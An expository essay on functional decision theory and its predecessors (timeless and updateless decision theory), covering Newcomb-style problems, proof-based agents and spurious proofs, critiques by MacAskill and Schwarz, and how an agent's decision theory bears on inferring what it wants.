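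## When two systems run the same decision computation

If a predictor simulates Mara, FDT recommends leaving the small box. If the predictor has only statistics about people like her, FDT's recommendation depends on whether the process that produces the forecast counts as running her decision computation. So an observer who thinks Mara follows FDT needs to know which systems she thinks are running that computation to predict her choice or infer from it what she wants.

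### From timeless to functional decision theory

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) represents an agent's decision as the output of an abstract computation that other physical systems may also carry out. In one of his examples, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses. Chewing gum lowers carriers' risk of death from 99 per cent to 89 per cent, but it is still a bad sign, because most chewers have the gene. Timeless decision theory recommends chewing gum, as CDT does, and taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, as EDT does.

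To show that the two problems differ, Yudkowsky asks what a CDT follower would commit to in advance. Before the prediction is made, she would commit to taking one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to put in the million. She has no reason to commit to avoiding gum, since that wouldn't remove the gene.

A related theory had already appeared in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) by Wei Dai, whose doubt about volition prompted Yudkowsky's 2003 formula. The paper describes an AI whose decision algorithm, S, receives an input X (everything the AI remembers and perceives) and must return an output. To choose one, the AI considers what would follow from each output S could return on X. Any program that calls S on X will receive the chosen output, and so will any program that calls a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S. If another subroutine returns only the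 first bit of S's output, the AI's choice determines that bit too.

This theory became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), because the agent doesn't discard possibilities that its evidence has ruled out. Suppose an AI has $100 and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, the predictor gives the AI $10,000 if it would have paid on heads. An AI that has seen heads gains nothing by paying. But Wei Dai's AI compares whole policies. A policy of paying leaves it with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. A policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so it pays. Paying is the better policy even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, because it costs $50 on average and so is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the $10,000 on tails by more than one percentage point.

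*Functional Decision Theory* calls the link between two systems that compute the same function "subjunctive dependence". For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If both are pink, their colours are not linked in this way, because if the owner of one had bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink.

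### The rule

The FDT rule is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

- P is the agent's credences, and x is what she has observed.
- G is a graph of which variables depend on which, including variables for the outputs of mathematical functions.
- a is a possible act, V is the utility of the outcome, and E is the expected value.
- "do" marks an intervention on a variable, and G determines what else changes as a result.
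- argmaxₐ picks the act with the highest expected value.

FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the equation. On the left, it is the act the agent chooses. On the right, it is a variable in her model representing her procedure's output. She can reason about this variable before she knows its value, as someone can reason about a sum before working it out.

In Newcomb's problem, G has one arrow from this variable to Mara's act and another to the forecast. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, setting the variable to "opaque box only" gives an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Setting it to "both boxes" gives 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. CDT intervenes on the act instead, so the forecast doesn't change.

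The result depends entirely on the arrow to the forecast. Judea Pearl worked out how to infer a causal graph from observations and experiments, but nobody has done the same for G. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Until someone solves it, an agent can follow the rule only if she already knows which forecasts depend on her computation.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

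One way to avoid drawing the arrows by hand is to have the agent prove where they are. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, writes the whole situation as a program that calls the agent. A lightly rewritten version is:

```
def world():
    small = 1000
    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return opaque + (small if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The agent returns 1 to take the opaque box or 2 to take both. The first call to agent() is the forecast and the second is the choice. Both programs are deterministic, and the agent can read their code. It searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". It then returns the A with the highest U it found. Here it can easily prove that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and that returning 2 yields 1,000, so it returns 1.

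Since the agent returns 1, the statement about returning 2 has a false premise, and in logic any conditional with a false premise is true. That includes "If agent() returns 2, then world() returns a billion", but the agent never finds a proof of this one. If it did, it would return 2 to get the billion but receive only 1,000, so its proof system would have proved something false. An agent can therefore compare acts sensibly even though all but one of them are logically impossible.

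In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) changes the forecast so that it calls a different program, agent2(), which always gives the same output as agent() but may have very different code. An agent that searched the code for its own name would find only the call that makes the choice, so it would treat the forecast as fixed and take both boxes. Slepnev's agent still takes one box if it can prove that the two programs give the same output. Nesov concludes that a description of a decision problem shouldn't specify what depends on the agent's choice, because the agent has to work this out.

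A 2026 online account of FDT drops this requirement to simplify the theory. It defines FDT as a search over policies for the one that earns the most when run by an environment program. In its version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the environment calls the same policy for both players, so cooperating earns 10 and defecting earns −5. The search needs no special kind of intervention, but whoever wrote the environment had already decided that the twin runs the agent's policy. If they had written the twin as a separate program with the same output, the search would hold the twin's move fixed and choose to defect.

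### A preference as a program

In the discussion of Slepnev's post, Nesov suggested that world(), a fixed program that computes utility, is a prototype of what a preference is. Another commenter objected that many programs compute the same function, so the function would be a better candidate. Nesov replied that world() takes no input, so it defines a single number, and how it defines that number is what matters.

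For example, Slepnev's world() returns 1,000,000 if the agent takes one box. A program whose only instruction is "return 1000000" returns the same value whatever the agent does. An agent whose preference is the first program has a reason to take one box, while an agent whose preference is the second has no reason to do anything. So an observer who knew how well things had turned out for Mara by her own standards would still not know what she wanted.

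A reader of *Controlling Constant Programs* noticed that world() contains the agent's beliefs about its surroundings as well as its wants. Suppose Mara's program returns 10 if she takes the left box and 4 if she takes the right one. She might prefer coffee and believe the coffee is on the left, or prefer tea and believe the tea is on the left. To correct her belief without changing her wants, someone would have to separate the two, which is the problem Wei Dai originally raised.

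### Spurious proofs

Suppose another world returns 1,000 if agent() returns 1, and 5 if it returns 2. The agent acts on the first proof it finds that compares both acts. If it first proves "returning 1 yields 1, and returning 2 yields 5", it returns 2 and gets 5. The comparison is then true, because returning 2 did yield 5, and "returning 1 yields 1" is a conditional with a false premise.

Finding the proof would therefore make its conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement itself. So the misleading proof can exist if the agent searches in an unlucky order.

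Slepnev's agent is safer because it keeps searching and acts on the highest utility it finds. If it searches for long enough, it also proves that returning 1 yields 1,000. Another safeguard, the "chicken rule", makes an agent perform any act as soon as it proves that it won't. If an agent with this rule proved the misleading comparison, it could also prove that it won't return 1, because returning 1 would yield 1 according to the comparison and 1,000 according to the code of world(). The rule would then make the agent return 1 and get 1,000, so the comparison would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove the comparison.

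These safeguards don't protect an agent that relies on credences instead of proofs. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined one that is 99 per cent confident of both halves of the misleading comparison. It returns 2 and gets 5, and both statements it was confident of are true. This is awkward for any definition of volition that corrects only false beliefs, because this agent has none but still gets 5 when it could have had 1,000.

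In another discussion, someone proposed giving the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that no act would be impossible. Someone replied that this recreates the original difficulty in Newcomb's problem. If the agent and the predictor's copy use separate random numbers, a random change in the agent's act is no evidence about the prediction, and the agent reasons much as CDT does. If they share random numbers, whoever set up the problem has in effect already told the agent where its copies are.

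### The two calculators

MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, denies that there is a fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to ours except that it displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't, so it shows −7336 for 6288 + 1048. If the sign means what it does here, the calculator works out the sum and then negates it. If people in that country use the sign for positive numbers, the calculator runs the same algorithm as ours. MacAskill thinks that whether the algorithms match depends on an arbitrary interpretation, and that the same is true of a predictor's simulation of Mara. If he is right, FDT would recommend one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another.

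The minus signs alone don't seem to establish this. On either interpretation, the foreign calculator shows −7336 exactly when the sum is 7336. Suppose a predictor's simulation writes "2" whenever Mara would return 1, and the predictor fills the opaque box when she reads "2". The box is still full if Mara would return 1, however the symbols are interpreted. Wei Dai's theory allows for this because it counts every logical consequence of the algorithm's output, not only exact copies of it.

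MacAskill's broader worry is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical system runs very many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match Mara's decision algorithm, then supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would also mean supposing that the economy was different. Chalmers's requirement that separate parts of an algorithm match separate parts of a system would exclude many such matches. A defender of FDT replied to MacAskill that a satisfactory account must exclude all of them, and that anyone who thinks suffering depends on which computations are running needs such an account anyway. This need is a good reason to look for such an account, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

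Even if everyone agreed on the interpretation, "computes the same function" would be too broad a test. Two programs that take no input compute the same function whenever they return the same output. A road sign that reads "1" would therefore match an agent that returns 1, but nobody thinks the sign depends on the agent's decision. Slepnev's agent handles this case correctly because it can prove that the sign would read "1" whatever the agent returned.

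But an agent that can run the predictor's program may treat the predictor like the road sign. Suppose the agent hasn't proved that the forecast must match its own choice. It runs the program, learns what is in the opaque box, and proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. A predictor who foresees this leaves the opaque box empty. Simple formal versions of FDT fail in cases like this. In these versions, whether a forecast depends on the agent's choice is determined partly by what the agent can prove, and in what order.

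### Program equivalence

No general algorithm can decide whether two programs compute the same function. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q and then returns 1. This program and one that returns 1 immediately compute the same function if and only if Q eventually stops. An algorithm that could decide every such comparison could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

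So some agents in Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem will never find out that agent2() matches them. This limits what an agent or an observer can know, but it doesn't support MacAskill's claim that there is no fact to know, because Q either stops or it doesn't. The limit applies to arbitrary programs. If two programs have finitely many possible inputs and must answer within a fixed number of steps, one can compare them by running both on every input. Two human brains would have far too many possible inputs to test this way.

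### Predictors that know very little

MacAskill points out that many predictors wouldn't need anything like Mara's algorithm. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, a predictor could ask only where a person comes from. On the most natural reading of FDT, the link between origin and choice is a mere statistical correlation, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the intuition in favour of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecast. He reports a suggestion from Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, that FDT's defenders could accept taking both boxes in this case.

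The dependence might also be partial. If a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that shaped how they think about such choices, and Mara did too, then supposing she decides differently might mean supposing they do as well. But that group would often be too small to change the forecast.

MacAskill also objects that FDT needs a sharp boundary between mere correlation and prediction. A lesion that directly controls the contents of the box is merely correlated with the agent's choice, while a person who inspects the lesion and fills the box accordingly is presumably predicting it. A slight change in the physical process might then reverse FDT's recommendation.

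An agent who is unsure about the boundary can avoid a sudden jump in her expectations by weighting each case by its probability. Suppose she has credence c that the forecast depends on her computation and always matches it, and her choice otherwise makes no difference to the forecast. Leaving the small box then has an expected gain of c × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so she should leave it if c is above one in a thousand. This makes the boundary less important in practice, but it assumes that there is a fact about where the boundary lies.

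### Supposing the impossible

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that the rule asks agents to suppose something mathematically impossible. If Mara's decision function outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "both boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the supposition implies that the opaque box would have been empty and also that it would have held a million dollars.

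Schwarz also doubts that the agent's credences would still obey the probability calculus. Under the supposition, she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, and basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a representation theorem by the philosopher James Joyce applies to FDT, but the theorem requires coherent credences under every supposition. If Schwarz is right, an observer can't rely on that theorem to infer an FDT follower's utilities from her preferences.

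Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the general worry by pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. Mathematicians can do this because they don't know which one is impossible, and an agent who is still deciding is in a similar position, since she doesn't yet know what she will choose. The defender who replied to MacAskill thinks formal theories of mathematical uncertainty answer part of the objection, but concedes that so far these theories have produced something closer to EDT than to FDT.

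The same defender argued that CDT has this problem too. If physics is mathematics, then supposing a different physical event also means supposing a mathematical impossibility. A reader replied that it is well defined to ask how a physical system would develop if its state suddenly changed. The defender agreed and withdrew the argument. CDT also needs someone to supply a graph, but we have a much better account of where its graph comes from.

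Another theory, subjective implication decision theory, avoids supposing anything about mathematical functions. The agent reasons about "my action" and believes it runs on a computer, C. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it also believes that a second computer, C', started in the same state and follows the same rules. It infers "if I cooperate, both computers cooperate" and "if I defect, both defect". Suppose it gets 10 if C' cooperates, plus 1 if C defects. It then expects 10 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

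This agent doesn't need to know which abstract function either computer runs. In Newcomb's problem, it only needs to believe that the predictor filled the box if and only if "I" will take one box. But the theory lacks some of what FDT was meant to provide. Its creator came to see it as quite similar to EDT, and it is vulnerable to spurious proofs unless the agent follows something like the chicken rule. The agent also won't pay if a predictor's coin has already landed heads, even though it would have agreed beforehand to a policy of paying.

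Schwarz would rather change what agents care about than how they decide. A CDT follower who cares enough about her twin already cooperates in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz thinks such agents would do well in a world like ours, where problems like Newcomb's almost never arise.

### Judging a policy before the evidence arrives

In MacAskill's best-known example, an agent who takes the left box will set off a bomb and burn to death, while taking the right box costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because her simulation of the agent took the right one. FDT recommends taking the left box, because if the agent's algorithm had output "left", the simulation would have done so too and there would almost certainly be no bomb.

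MacAskill thinks this is absurd. He proposes that an agent who knows exactly what each option leads to should take the one with the highest utility. This principle is close to Yudkowsky's own 2003 definition of volition as the decision someone would make with perfect information.

Defenders of FDT reply that one should judge a policy by its expected outcome before the evidence arrived. Someone whose policy is to take the left-hand box almost always pays nothing but dies in one case in 10²⁴, while someone whose policy is to take the right-hand box almost always pays $100. The first policy is better unless dying is worse than losing about $10²⁶. On this view, a person who finds the bomb is like a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost. But the gambler can no longer avoid the loss, whereas the person who finds the bomb can still save her life by paying $100.

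Schwarz's example of a man deciding whether to have a child raises a similar difficulty. The man is sure that a child would make him miserable, but he thinks his father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose he values a childless life at 50, a miserable life with a child at 20, and never existing at 0, and his credence that his father followed FDT is 0.7. If FDT's output were "have a child", he would get 20. If it were "don't", he would exist only if his father hadn't followed FDT, so his expected value would be 0.3 × 50 = 15. FDT therefore recommends having the child, although he already exists and would get 50 by not having one.

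Demski's essay *coherent care* is more moderate. He argues against theories that simply update on whatever the agent sees, such as CDT and EDT, but he allows some kinds of updating and doesn't claim that updateless decision theory is perfect. Updateless theories still attract interest partly because a CDT follower who could rewrite her own decision procedure would often replace it before meeting a predictor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results about when agents that use several versions of the updateless theory would keep their properties over time.

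### Does each task presuppose the other?

Anyone who wants to apply FDT on Mara's behalf needs her utilities. Wei Dai acknowledged this in 2009, when he called it a major open problem to translate someone's preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs. But to infer her utilities from her choices in Newcomb's problem, an observer has to know whether she follows FDT and which systems she thinks run her computation.

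An observer who can look inside the agent can avoid this circularity. Ku's procedure searches the causal structure of a brain for the wants and the decision rule together, and it doesn't require FDT to be the right theory of choice. An agent that applies FDT to its own decisions doesn't face the circularity either, because it already has its utilities. Slepnev's agent, for example, starts with the goal of making world() return a high number.

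Both tasks require an account of what it takes to run a computation, but in different degrees of detail. A lookup table copied from the coffee-fetching maximiser could predict it perfectly, and under FDT, the table's forecasts would count as depending on the maximiser's decision function. But the table has no separate parts for credences and utilities, so an observer couldn't find the maximiser's liking for coffee by searching the table for those parts. An account detailed enough for FDT may therefore be too coarse for finding out what an agent wants.

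If Mara follows FDT, the definition of her volition also depends on the graph G. Suppose she thinks the predictor simulated her, but a coin toss filled the opaque box. Correcting her beliefs removes the arrow from her decision computation to the forecast, so her volition is to take both boxes. If the predictor instead used statistics about Scots, her beliefs can be corrected only if there is a fact about whether those statistics depend on her computation. If MacAskill is right that there is no such fact, Mara has no single set of accurate beliefs, and her volition is undefined even given every physical detail of her brain and the predictor's.

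Revealing what is in the opaque box raises a further difficulty for FDT. In transparent Newcomb, the forecast is about what Mara would do on seeing the million, so if she follows FDT she leaves the small box even though she knows what both boxes contain. In the ordinary problem, the forecast is about what she would do without seeing inside. If someone then shows her the contents, her decision function receives a different input from the one in the forecast. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes that her decision function gives a different output for one problem may hold its outputs for other problems fixed. If so, the informed Mara can take both boxes without changing the forecast about the uninformed one. Otherwise, she should still leave the small box.
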